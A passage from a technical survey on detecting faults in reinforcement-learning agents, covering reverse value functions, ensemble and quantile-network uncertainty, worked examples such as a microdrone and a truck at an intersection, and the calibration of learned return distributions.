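The expected reverse return for a state is called a reverse GVF. An ordinary value function averages over where the agent might go next, while a reverse GVF averages over where it might have come from. In the main experiment, the healthy drone moves clockwise one time in ten. It spends a quarter of its time at each location, so one arrival in ten at L1 comes from the charger and the other nine come from L2. (Failed moves leave the total unchanged at L1, L2 and L3, so they drop out of the equations.) This gives

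v̄(L1) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (1 + v̄(L2)),

v̄(L2) = 0.1 × (2 + v̄(L1)) + 0.9 × (1 + v̄(L3)),

v̄(L3) = 0.1 × (2 + v̄(L2)) + 0.9 × 1.

The table shows the solutions, together with the averages for a drone with the leaky engine or the broken navigation system from the first section.

| Where the drone is | Healthy | Leaky engine | Broken navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3.5% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| L2 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
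| L3 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| L4, on arrival | 4.4% | 8.4% | 7.5% |

The navigation fault is easier to spot if the owner finds the drone at L3 than at L1. At L3, a healthy drone has usually come straight from the charger and used 1% of its battery, while the broken one has usually taken the long way round and used 6%. At L1, the broken drone has usually used 2%, which a healthy drone has also used on one visit in ten. The broken drone's average use at L1 is lower than the healthy drone's, so an alarm for high battery use would tend to miss the fault there.

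The reverse Bellman equation is the general rule for computing the expected past total at a state. For every state and action that could have led there, we add the reward for that step to the discounted past total at the earlier state. We then average the results, weighting each by the probability that the agent arrived that way. These probabilities depend on how often the agent visits each earlier state, which we don't need to know to compute an ordinary value function.

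### Learning backward

Reverse TD learns these values from experience:

V̄(Sₜ) ← V̄(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁)V̄(Sₜ₋₁) − V̄(Sₜ)].

The update for reverse returns works like ordinary TD learning, except that it corrects the estimate for the state the agent has just reached, using the estimate for the state it has just left. Suppose the estimates for L2 and L1 are both 3, and the drone moves from L2 to L1 using 1%. The target is 1 + 3 = 4, so with α = 0.1 the estimate for L1 rises to 3.1.

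Bootstrapping is optional here too, because the reverse return is already known when the agent reaches the state. An engineer can fit a prediction to the observed totals instead. Zhang and colleagues compared five settings between full bootstrapping and plain fitting on the randomly wandering drone. Predictions were more accurate in the settings that relied more on bootstrapping, which the researchers attribute to the large variance of individual totals. Plain fitting could still suit a detector with plenty of healthy data from the deployed policy, since it avoids the errors that bootstrapping can add to a distribution.

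Zhang and colleagues proved that reverse TD converges if the predictor is linear, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent's movements are ergodic. Ergodic means that the agent keeps returning to all its states and doesn't do so in a fixed rhythm. The drone meets this condition only because some moves fail. If every move succeeded, it would be at L2 or L4 on every second step and at neither on the other steps. Convergence also requires the discounting to make the influence of the distant past die away, which happens here because the charger resets the total.

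The learned value describes an agent that has been running for a long time. If the drone left the charger one step ago and is now at L1, it has used exactly 2%, whatever the long-run average.

The reverse equation works in much the same way for whole distributions. The distribution at L1 is a mixture of the distributions at the places the drone could have come from, each shifted by the battery used on the last move. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge to a single set of distributions and approximated them with quantile regression. For each transition, their algorithm adds the reward to the discounted quantiles of the earlier state and uses the results as targets for the quantiles of the later state.

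Reverse returns are harder than forward returns to learn off-policy, that is, from data collected by a different policy. If the training drone visits L2 twice as often as the deployed drone will, too many of its arrivals at L1 come from L2, even after the algorithm corrects for the different action probabilities. The algorithm therefore also needs the density ratio, which is how often the deployed policy visits each state divided by how often the training policy does. Zhang and colleagues' proof for off-policy learning assumes that this ratio is known exactly.

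*A Unified Off-Policy Evaluation Approach for General Value Function* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient temporal-difference learning (GTD), a standard off-policy method, can make large errors when learning reverse values. Its example is a process with three states whose correct reverse values are about 8.2, 9.0 and 9.0. For some training data, GTD settles on an answer with an error of at least 3, even though the predictor could represent the correct values perfectly. The paper's own method, GenTD, estimates the density ratio while it learns the values. Xu and colleagues proved that its error is limited by how well the linear predictors can represent the values and the ratio.

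### The microdrone experiment

Zhang and colleagues first trained 20 quantiles for each location. The training drone chose both directions equally often, and the algorithm reweighted its moves to match the target policy, which goes clockwise one time in ten. Clockwise moves got a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and counterclockwise moves got a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The algorithm left out the density ratio, which was harmless because both policies spend a quarter of the time at each location.

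They then ran the target policy for 10,000 healthy steps and 10,000 steps with either the leaky engine or the broken navigation. At every step, they computed the interval score from the current reverse return and the learned quantiles, with a tolerance of Δ = 1 and normal curves of width σ = 1. The score, averaged over 30 runs, rose clearly after either fault began.

However, the score was already above 0.5 before the fault, which worried two of the conference reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The high score is mostly due to the settings. Even if a healthy drone always used the same amount, a normal curve of width 1 would have 32% of its probability outside the tolerance, so the score could never fall below 0.32. The table shows the results we would get for the real drone with exact quantiles.

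| Condition | Average score | Share of steps scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.52 | 11% |
| Leaky engine | 0.78 | 42% |
| Broken navigation | 0.81 | 48% |

The averages separate clearly, but single scores overlap. A healthy drone's score varies between about 0.38 and almost 1, depending on its recent route. Averaging 30 runs hides this variation, but an owner who returns from a trip has only one reading from one drone. At a threshold of 0.9, a check based on that reading would miss each fault more than half of the time and cause a false alarm on one in nine healthy checks.

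Zhang and colleagues tracked training using the error in the mean reverse return, which does not test the quantiles. A lower error of this kind also does not always mean a better predictor. *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) gives an example in which an estimator that only follows a signal has a lower error than one that anticipates it.

### The Reacher experiment

The second test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to move its tip to a target. Whenever the arm comes within 0.02 of the target, the simulator places the arm and a new target at random. The reverse return adds up the rewards since this last happened. Zhang and colleagues trained a controller that earned about −4 per episode. Their target policy added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the controller's actions, while the policy that collected the training data used a standard deviation of 0.5. A neural network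 with two hidden layers of 64 units predicted 20 quantiles for each state.

They tested three levels of each fault. The policy fault increased the noise to 0.9, 1.8 or 2.7, and the reward fault subtracted 1, 5 or 10 points from the reward on half of the steps. The score became high at every level of both faults. These are large faults. Even the mildest reward fault subtracts 0.5 points per step on average, so in eight steps the agent loses as many extra points as it loses in a typical healthy episode.

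The score was above 0.8 before any fault began, so a fault could add less than 0.2. Zhang and colleagues explain that rewards vary more in Reacher than in the drone example because the policy is highly random. A wide distribution raises the interval score even for healthy totals, and they acknowledge that this makes false alarms more likely. The spread doesn't have to be extreme, since the average score would be about 0.8 at these settings if the healthy totals were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.7.

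The learned distributions may also have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the same training procedure as for the drone, which corrects for action probabilities but not for how often each policy visits each state. In Reacher, a policy with five times as much noise probably visits different states, so the omission could have caused errors in the distributions. Their results don't show how much of the high healthy score comes from real randomness and how much from errors in the quantiles. To find out, they could have compared the predicted quantiles with the totals from the 10,000 healthy steps.

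### Would a simpler detector have worked?

Zhang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and state that simple heuristics would outperform it in both domains, although they give no figures. They leave the alarm threshold and the large variance of the reverse return as open problems. The conference's meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but called the empirical results a significant weakness because the anomaly experiments included no comparisons. The meta-reviewer suggested three easy alternatives: counting how often the drone takes each action, adding up the reward over every N steps, and monitoring the error of an ordinary value function.

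The second suggestion works very well for the drone. Suppose the monitor adds up battery use over ten moves, ignoring the drone's location, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 15%. Leaving failed moves aside, a healthy drone would set off the alarm in about one window in 600. The monitor would catch the leaky engine in 97% of windows and the broken navigation in more than 99.9%. It needs only a running total and a counter, so the reverse return has no real advantage in memory. The comparison isn't quite even, because ten moves provide more evidence than the three or so in a typical reverse return. But the owner who finds the drone at L1 could read the last ten-move total just as easily.

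Zhang and colleagues also didn't test their main reason for learning a distribution, which is that a difference from the mean is hard to turn into a decision. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a detector that uses only the expected reverse return, so they didn't measure how much the distribution helps.

In the drone example, such a comparison might well have shown no benefit. Suppose one alarm goes off when the interval score exceeds 0.9, and another when the total is more than 2.4 points from the expected value for that location. If the quantiles and means are exact, both alarms go off for the same totals at all four locations, so they raise the same false alarms and catch the same faults.

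The distribution contains more information than the mean, including which totals are impossible. A healthy drone at L3, for example, can have used 1% or 4% of its battery, but never 3%. The interval score loses this information because it smooths over these gaps. Averaged over all four locations, the leaky drone's total is impossible for a healthy one on about 31% of its steps. A detector with the exact distribution and an accurate battery gauge could catch those steps without false alarms. It would have no advantage in detecting the broken navigation, which changes how often each total occurs but not which totals are possible.

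Reverse returns may be more useful for signals that depend strongly on the agent's state, where a plain running total would vary too much to be useful. A delivery robot at the top of a steep hill should have used more battery than one at the bottom, and a reverse GVF can account for this without storing the route. Neither the drone nor Reacher was chosen to test this advantage over a running total.

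The tests by Greenberg and Mannor also look back at rewards the agent has already received, and can raise an alarm before the first episode ends. They consider only the time step within the episode, not the agent's state. But the evidence for them is stronger, because Greenberg and Mannor controlled the false-alarm rate and compared their tests with standard alternatives. An engineer who has reward logs from many healthy episodes should probably start with these tests.

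### Later work on reverse value functions

Researchers have since used reverse value functions mainly for learning and control. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) uses one to estimate the cost an agent has accumulated by the time it reaches a state, so that the agent can keep its total cost within a fixed limit. A battery monitor needs a similar estimate, but the paper uses it to choose actions. *From Past to Future* (2023) combines backward and forward value functions into one that covers both the rewards so far and those still to come. The paper proves that the updates converge when the agent stores a separate value for each state.

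Xu and colleagues come closest to continuing the work on anomalies. They list anomaly detection among the uses of reverse GVFs and show that its equation fits their method. Their experiments, however, estimate gradients in a problem with seven states and two actions, where GenTD came much closer to the correct reverse values than GTD. GenTD could help an engineer train a reverse predictor from another policy's data. But the work covers expected values with linear predictors, and none of these three works measures how often an alarm based on reverse returns would be right.

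## Wide predictions and surprising outcomes

The scores described so far measure how improbable an outcome was, so they can be computed only after it occurs. A monitor can also raise an alarm when the predicted return distribution is unusually wide. This alarm can go off before the agent acts, which leaves time for a backup controller to take over. It also works when nobody computes a reward after deployment, because the network's only inputs are the current state and action.

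A wide prediction can occur without a surprising outcome, and a surprising outcome without a wide prediction. The delivery robot's prediction is wide in the busy lobby, where a return of −14 is ordinary, and narrow in the corridor, where the same return is surprising. If a wheel jams halfway down the corridor, the prediction the robot made at the entrance can't reflect it.

An alarm based on width can react to a fault only if the fault changes the network's input, either directly or by taking the agent to unusual states. The leaky drone's network receives only the drone's location, so at L1 it predicts the same distribution, with the same width, whether or not the engine leaks. Only the battery total differs.

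### Two sources of width

A prediction can be wide because the outcome is random or because the network has learned too little about the situation. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that would remain even if the predicted return distribution were exactly right. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions and randomness in the policy as the sources of aleatoric uncertainty in RL. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce it, but an extra input might, as yesterday's door did for the agent that alternates between two doors. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which return distribution is correct, and more data reduces it. Epistemic uncertainty is the useful kind for anomaly detection, because the lobby is random every day, including days without an anomaly.

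Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this distinction into formulas for quantile networks. Many different settings of a network's weights θ can fit the same training data. Let yᵢ be the value that a network with weights θ predicts for quantile i. Then

epistemic = meanᵢ[var_θ(yᵢ)],

aleatoric = varᵢ[mean_θ(yᵢ)].

We calculate the epistemic part by measuring how much the plausible networks disagree about each quantile, then averaging over the quantiles. We calculate the aleatoric part by averaging the networks' predictions for each quantile, then measuring how spread out those averages are. Clements and colleagues proved that the two parts add up to the total variance of all the predicted values.

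Suppose that only two networks, A and B, are plausible, that they are equally likely, and that each predicts two quantiles.

| | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Network B | −20 | 0 | −10 | 100 |
| Average of A and B | −15 | −5 | −10 | 25 |

The bottom row gives an aleatoric variance of 25. For each quantile, the two predictions lie 5 points on either side of their average, so the epistemic variance is also 25. The total, 50, is the variance of the four numbers −10, −10, −20 and 0.

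### Why one network's spread mixes them

Clements and colleagues proved that the variance of a single quantile network, the natural estimate of randomness, is too high on average whenever the plausible networks disagree about the shape of the distribution. In the example, this variance is 0 or 100, depending on which network the training produced. The average is 50, twice the aleatoric variance.

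Rearranging their formulas shows how much of the disagreement leaks into a single network's spread:

average variance of one network = aleatoric + epistemic − variance of the networks' means.

Networks A and B have the same mean, so they disagree only about shape, and all of that disagreement ends up in the average spread. Suppose instead that one network predicts returns of −11 and −9 while the other predicts −31 and −29. The epistemic variance is 100, but each network's own variance is only 1. Disagreement about where the distribution lies doesn't widen any single prediction, so an engineer with just one of these networks would see a narrow prediction that might be 20 points off.

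Computing the formulas exactly would require a large number of networks. Clements and colleagues instead use two networks, trained to behave like independent random draws from the plausible ones. Half the average squared difference between their quantiles estimates the epistemic variance, and the covariance of their quantiles estimates the aleatoric variance. Both estimates are correct on average, but those from a single pair of networks can be far off. They become more precise with more quantiles if the network's outputs are uncorrelated.

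One experiment tested the aleatoric estimate on an agent that has to reach a goal near a cliff. The route along the ledge earns 4.8 on average, but a gust of wind can knock the agent off. A detour always earns 4. Two cautious agents, which penalized actions with high aleatoric uncertainty, learned to take the detour. The agent that used one network's variance took longer to find it and fell more often while learning, because it overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty.

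The independence assumption can fail. In networks with ten units per hidden layer, the outputs were strongly correlated and the uncertainty estimates were poor, while networks with a hundred units did much better. The agent's two networks also learn from the same bootstrapped targets, so an error in those targets doesn't appear as disagreement between them. Clements and colleagues describe the resulting estimate as the uncertainty of one step rather than of the whole return. They wanted it for exploration, where it only has to identify states the agent has seldom visited.

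### A truck at a blind intersection

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, used both kinds of uncertainty to decide when a simulated truck should stop using its learned policy. The 12-meter truck has to cross an intersection where buildings hide part of the crossing traffic. Once a second, it chooses whether to stop, keep its speed or go. The reward is 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or near miss. The other cars don't react to the truck, which makes its mistakes more visible than in normal traffic.

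The agent is an ensemble of ten networks trained separately for the same task. Each member is an IQN trained on its own random half of the experience. Each also contains a second network with fixed random weights, whose output is added to the prediction. During training, the adjustable network learns to compensate for this random output, but only in situations that appear in the data. In other situations the random outputs still affect the predictions, so the members' predictions tend to differ.

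The truck follows its learned policy only if two variances are below their limits:

var_τ[mean_k(Z)] < σₐ² and var_k[mean_τ(Z)] < σₑ².

Here Z is the return that member k predicts at quantile level τ. The first variance uses the aleatoric formula above. The second compares only the members' mean returns, so it does not measure disagreement about the shape of the distribution and would be zero for networks A and B. If either variance is too high, the truck stops before the intersection. If it can no longer stop in time, it follows the learned policy anyway.

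Hoel and colleagues first tested the agents in the same kind of dense traffic used in training. They also tested a single IQN, which can use only the limit on return variance. Each result is an average over five trained agents with 1,000 test runs each.

| Agent | Limit σₐ | Limit σₑ | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single IQN | none | – | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Single IQN | 2.0 | – | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
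| Single IQN | 1.0 | – | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Ensemble | none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble | 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble | 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

For the single IQN, the strictest limit removed the collisions but nearly doubled the crossing time. In one case, a car had slowed down behind another that was turning off. The agent predicted that the car would turn too, with a small probability of a collision. The return variance was 12, so any lower limit would have made the truck wait.

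Some of the extra waiting probably had nothing to do with collisions, because return variance measures every kind of unpredictability, including harmless kinds. The discount factor is 0.95 per second, so crossing in 5 seconds is worth about 7.7 points and crossing in 15 seconds about 4.6. If both are equally likely, the return has a standard deviation of about 1.5, and a limit of 1.0 stops the truck even if no collision is possible.

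The return-variance limit would have done badly here as an anomaly detector, because the traffic was normal and every stop would count as a false alarm. It is better understood as a risk limit, since stopping can be a reasonable precaution even when nothing is wrong.

### Traffic faster than in training

To test unfamiliar conditions, Hoel and colleagues gradually raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 meters per second, the maximum in training, to 25. They started the truck close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would add no ordinary randomness. Without a limit on disagreement within the ensemble, collisions increased considerably as the cars got faster. A strict enough limit prevented this increase. An ensemble that learned only mean returns did similarly well. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but the truck more often waited until the run timed out.

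The result fits the requirement that a fault must change the network's input. The truck's input includes the speed of every visible car, so a car at 23 meters per second gives the network a value outside the training range. Hoel and colleagues don't report testing the return-variance limit on this faster traffic, so the experiment doesn't show that a single network would have missed it. They also don't report how often the disagreement limit stopped the truck unnecessarily.

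The limit on disagreement also helped in normal traffic. With σₐ = 1.5, adding the limit removed the remaining collisions and increased the crossing time by less than two seconds. The researchers suggest that some dangerous situations were rare in training, so the members still disagreed about them. Like the rare European traffic sign from the first section, such situations are ones the system was designed to handle but the network had little training on.

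The mean-only ensemble drove reasonably well in normal traffic even with the random networks switched off or with only three members. But the scale of the random networks and the number of members largely determined how well the members' disagreement identified dangerous situations in faster traffic. An engineer who tests only performance in normal traffic could therefore deploy an ensemble that is nearly useless as a monitor. The full ensemble also took 96 hours to train, compared with 24 for the single IQN.

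### Using one network's spread as an alarm

Training ten networks takes a lot of computation. *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (Stan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether one network is enough. It used CartPole, a simple simulation in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A well-trained network should therefore predict a narrow distribution, and Stan hypothesized that the distribution would widen if the physics changed.

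Stan trained one QR-DQN agent with ten quantiles on a pole of length 0.5, then ran it for 100 episodes at each of several lengths. Stan measured spread as the distance between the predicted 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles for the chosen action, averaged over the second half of each episode. A pole length counted as different if its mean spread exceeded the mean spread at 0.5 by more than 0.01.

| Pole length | Mean spread | Flagged as different |
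|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | yes |
| 0.45 | 0.19 | no |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.19 | – |
| 0.55 | 0.19 | no |
| 1 | 2.18 | yes |
| 2 | 2.64 | yes |
| 3 | 2.19 | yes |
| 10 | 1.45 | yes |
| 20 | 1.03 | yes |

The rule flagged every large change and ignored the two small ones, which had no effect on how well the agent balanced the pole. But the spread peaks at length 2 and falls to less than half its peak at length 20, although a pole of length 20 differs far more from the one in training. Stan concludes that the spread increases as the physics moves further from training, but the measurements support this only up to length 2. A small spread could therefore mean either a small change or a very large one.

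At a pole length of 0.1, the agent still balances the pole for the full 500 steps, but the spread of its predicted returns is three times the normal value. The resulting alarm is correct if the goal is to detect any departure from training, but it is a false alarm if the goal is to predict failure. Stan suggests that a very short pole responds more sharply to the cart's movements, which makes the predictions less certain.

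The network's input is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not the pole's length, so the spread can change only if the agent reaches different states. This is probably why lengths of 0.45 and 0.55 left the spread unchanged, since the agent would have passed through nearly the same states as before.

The large values are also harder to interpret when the agent fails early, because the second half of the episode then consists mostly of the steps before the pole falls. A falling pole of the original length might also produce a wide prediction, since a trained agent rarely lets the pole fall. To separate the effect of falling from that of the changed length, one could push the original pole off balance and compare the spread of the predictions at the same angles and speeds.

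The study also used only one agent and one random seed, so the fall in spread after length 2 might not appear in another agent. The threshold of 0.01 wasn't critical for these lengths, because the nearest flagged length was 0.41 above normal, but Stan tested no lengths between 0.55 and 1. The comparison used averages over 100 episodes and gives no false-alarm rate for a single episode. Because the measure uses the second half of an episode, it is available only after the episode ends, when the agent may already have failed.

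Once an episode ends, its return would often be better evidence of an anomaly than the width of the predicted distribution. CartPole gives one point per step, so with γ = 0.99 a long successful run has a return close to 100, while a run that ends after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5. If the network predicts nearly 100 at the start with a spread of about 1, a return of 39.5 is extremely surprising, even though the narrow prediction gave little sign of a problem.

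### Why unfamiliar input can make a prediction narrow or wide

Training constrains a network's quantiles only on inputs like those in the data. Suppose a simple network has one input x, which was always 1 during training, and the return was always 10. The network predicts two quantiles:

lower = 10 + b(x − 1), upper = 10 + a(x − 1).

When x = 1, both quantiles are 10 whatever a and b are, so the training loss doesn't depend on them. If x then changes to 3, with a = 3 and b = −2, the quantiles are 16 and 6, and the prediction becomes wide. If a and b are both 4, the quantiles are both 18, and the prediction is as narrow as before, however far it is from the real return. Real networks are more complicated, but they have the same problem because the gap between two quantiles is also learned, and nothing forces it to grow outside the training data.

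This is consistent with Stan's results, where the spread first rose and then fell. It also means that neither narrow nor wide predictions can be taken at face value. In a version of the game Breakout, Prasad found wide predictions even for states where the ball was already lost and every possible future had the same return.

An ensemble reveals some of these errors. Suppose a second network also has equal slopes, but with a = b = −1. At x = 3 it predicts 8 for both quantiles, while the first predicts 18. Each prediction is narrow, so only comparing them shows that neither is reliable. At x = 1 both networks predict 10, so they disagree only when the input is unfamiliar.

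Disagreement between networks also affects how to score an outcome. If a detector pools the predictions of networks A and B, the pooled distribution ranges from −20 to 0, and few returns in that range will look improbable. Pooling prevents some false alarms in unfamiliar states, but it also hides real faults there. The detector should report the networks' disagreement separately, because when they disagree strongly, a low surprise score is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

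### When every member is wrong

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, point out that ensemble members can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they all start out identical, or if the architecture and learning rule push them toward the same prediction. To address this, they add the squared distance between the ensemble's mean prediction and the bootstrapped training target.

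For example, suppose every member predicts that the randomly wandering drone will use 6% of its battery from L1, when the correct value is 4.5%. The members agree, so the disagreement is zero. If we ignore failed moves and assume the value for L2 is correct, the target is either 1 or 8, and the average squared distance from 6 is (25 + 4)/2 = 14.5. A perfect prediction of 4.5 would still have an average squared distance of 12.25 because the drone moves at random. The difference, 2.25, is the square of the 1.5-point error.

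Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used this measure to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again. With ten quantile predictors, it gave better median scores on 57 Atari games than choosing by TD error. The extra term needs an observed reward, so a monitor can't compute the measure in advance, and a single observation can't separate the 2.25 from the 12.25. The monitor would have to average the term over many steps, as with any other TD error.

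Other researchers try to keep the ensemble members from agreeing too easily. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which detects unfamiliar conditions from differences between value networks, discusses training losses that encourage such differences. More variety among members makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out. In Prasad's audit, a five-member ensemble removed only some of the false differences in risk.

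### Disagreement and lost performance

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tests ensemble disagreement on a larger problem, controlling a simulated local power grid. The agent sets generators, batteries and transformers to keep costs low and voltages within limits. Several IQNs predict its return, and Zhang also switches off random parts of each IQN to vary the predictions more. The epistemic score is the average squared distance between each predicted set of quantiles and the average set, as in Clements and colleagues' formula.

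The aleatoric score, by contrast, averages the variances of the individual predictions. For networks A and B it would be 50 instead of 25, so part of the disagreement counts twice. Zhang showed that this score rises when the grid becomes more random, as it should. A fuller test would also check that it stays the same when conditions are unfamiliar but no more random.

Zhang used the epistemic score to distinguish normal days from abnormal ones, such as those with sensor noise, surges in demand or drops in solar power. With eleven networks, a randomly chosen abnormal day had a higher score than a randomly chosen normal day 98.6% of the time. Four simple detectors measured only how unusual the agent's inputs were, and the best of them reached 97.7%. With seven networks, the epistemic score reached 97.1%, lower than three of the four simple detectors. At a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal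 days, the eleven networks raised false alarms on 5.8% of normal days. If one day in 10,000 were abnormal, about one alarm in 600 would be real.

The ensemble had a clearer advantage in identifying which abnormal days were harmful. Zhang measured harm as the reward the agent lost relative to a reference controller. This loss had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the epistemic score and between −0.16 and −0.22 with the simple detectors' scores. An unusual input doesn't necessarily affect the return, and a detector that uses only inputs can't show whether it does. Disagreement about returns seems to contain some of that information, although the correlation is far from perfect.

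Zhang then let a slower, conventional controller take over whenever the score exceeded a threshold. Using examples in which the agent had performed badly, Zhang set the threshold to miss no more than a chosen share of them. With that share at 10%, the conventional controller took over in 76% of the test runs and removed 94% of the excess cost from violated grid limits in the critical cases. At 20%, it took over in 62% of runs and removed 88%. This rule limits missed failures rather than false alarms, so it suits a system with a reliable backup that uses few resources. Zhang had to set the threshold separately for each ensemble because independently trained ensembles produced scores on different scales.

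## Whether learned return distributions match real ones

An anomaly score based on a predicted return distribution is only as reliable as the prediction. Conformal calibration can correct the overall false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show whether the prediction for a particular state is right. An engineer can check this by running the agent many times from one state or by comparing predictions with outcomes over many different runs.

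### Many runs from one state

The most direct check requires a simulator that can save and restore states. The engineer runs the fixed policy from a saved state a few thousand times, with new randomness each time, and compares the returns with the predicted distribution.

The tail probability is the most useful quantity to compare for a detector. If the predicted distribution is right, about 20 of 2,000 returns should have a predicted tail probability below 1%, though chance could easily produce any count from 11 to 29. A count of 100 would mean the alarm goes off five times too often in this state. A count of zero would mean the predicted tail is too long, so the detector is likely to miss faults in this state.

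The check is much weaker for rare alarms. An alarm designed to go off once in 10,000 healthy runs would usually not go off in any of the 2,000. Even if its real rate were five times higher, the chance of seeing no alarms in all 2,000 runs would be more than a third. The check also compares the prediction only with the simulator, and a physical robot can't return to exactly the same state thousands of times.

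### Coverage over many runs

Coverage is the share of real outcomes that fall inside a predicted interval. A calibrated 90% interval should contain the outcome about 90% of the time, and *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) uses the term coverage error for the difference between an interval's stated percentage and its actual coverage. Coverage can be measured from a log of healthy operation because the runs don't have to start from the same state.

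A predictor can have perfect coverage on average and still be wrong in every state. The delivery robot's mean return is −10 in both the corridor and the lobby, but the standard deviation is 1 in the corridor and 6 in the lobby. Suppose the network predicts an equal mixture of the two distributions in both places. Its 90% interval runs from −17.7 to −2.3, which contains practically every healthy return from the corridor and 80% of those from the lobby. If the robot starts equally often from both places, the average coverage is exactly 90%. But an alarm based on this interval would flag one in five healthy lobby runs and miss a corridor return of −14, four standard deviations below the mean.

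Measuring coverage separately for each place would reveal the error. But for a robot with a camera, almost every input is new, so the engineer has to decide which inputs to group together. Predictions can still be wrong for some inputs in a group whose overall coverage looks correct.

### Why more data may not correct the distribution

For a fixed policy, the distributional Bellman equation leads to the correct distributions, but only if the algorithm keeps each distribution in full. C51 and quantile regression keep only a limited set of numbers for each one. Rowland and colleagues showed in 2019 that this discards information that later updates need.

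Suppose an algorithm stores only the median return of each state. From the current state, the agent moves to state A with probability 0.6 and to state B with probability 0.4, with no reward or discounting on this step. The return from A is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so its median is 0. The return from B is always 10. The real return from the current state is therefore 10 with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64, and its median is 10. But because the algorithm stores only medians, it treats every return from A as 0. It therefore calculates the probability of a return of 10 as 0.4 and the median as 0. More data wouldn't correct this error, because the stored medians for A and B are already correct.

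Means don't have this problem. The mean return is 4 from A and 10 from B, so the overall mean is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, which is correct. Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics "Bellman closed" if its values at the next states are enough to compute its values at the current state exactly. They proved that, among statistics that are averages of some function of the return, essentially only the moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) are Bellman closed. The statistics that C51 and quantile regression learn are not Bellman closed.

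More atoms or quantiles reduce the error, but the guarantees are weak at the sizes in common use. For C51 with K atoms, the 2019 paper limits the average error in the learned statistics to

γ / (2(1 − γ)(K − 1)).

With 51 atoms and γ = 0.99, the bound on the error in the learned statistics is 0.99. The statistics lie between 0 and 1, so this bound rules out almost no error. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 5,000 atoms. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) gives a different bound, which shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of atoms.

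*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) shows that with N quantiles, the average distance between the learned and real distributions is at most the range of possible returns divided by 2N(1 − γ). With 200 quantiles and γ = 0.99, that bound is a quarter of the range. These bounds are worst cases, and the 2019 paper notes that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice. The quantile bound is also much tighter when there is little randomness. It falls to zero in a deterministic environment, while C51 still adds variance at every projection, so a nearly deterministic machine is a good candidate for quantiles.

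The 2023 paper also gives an example of a wrong limit. An agent moves between two states and gets a reward of 2 in one and −1 in the other, with γ = 0.9. The highest conceivable return is 20, but the agent would have to stay in the better state forever, which has probability zero. With two quantiles per state, the algorithm still puts half the probability on 20. The upper estimate for the better state ends up bootstrapping from itself, and it stays at 20 because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.

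With 100 quantiles, the fit is very close overall, but one quantile remains at 20, which no real return could exceed. This would matter to a detector because an alarm for high returns depends on the outermost quantiles.

Some quantiles don't have a single correct value. With 51 quantiles, the drone's middle level is exactly 0.5. Half of its trips from L1 use 1% of the battery and the rest use at least 4%, so any value from 1% to 4% satisfies the balance condition. In a similar case, Rowland and colleagues found that the estimates wandered at random within a region and never settled. A detector that looks for gaps between possible totals could then find a quantile at 3%, a total that is impossible for a healthy drone. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) points out that ordinary TD learning doesn't have multiple end points like this.

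The 2023 analysis proved that quantile learning converges to a limit when the policy is fixed and a table stores separate values for each state. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that, with suitable step sizes, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates, and that doubling the number of quantiles takes about twice as many updates for the same accuracy. This error is measured from the algorithm's limit, which may differ from the real distribution. Gan and colleagues conclude that convergence does not guarantee that intervals taken from the quantiles have the right coverage.

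Neural networks add further errors because they must generalize from the states in the data to other states. Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan argue that the projection step, which fits each target distribution into the form the network can represent, strongly affects this generalization.

### Better play does not require accurate distributions

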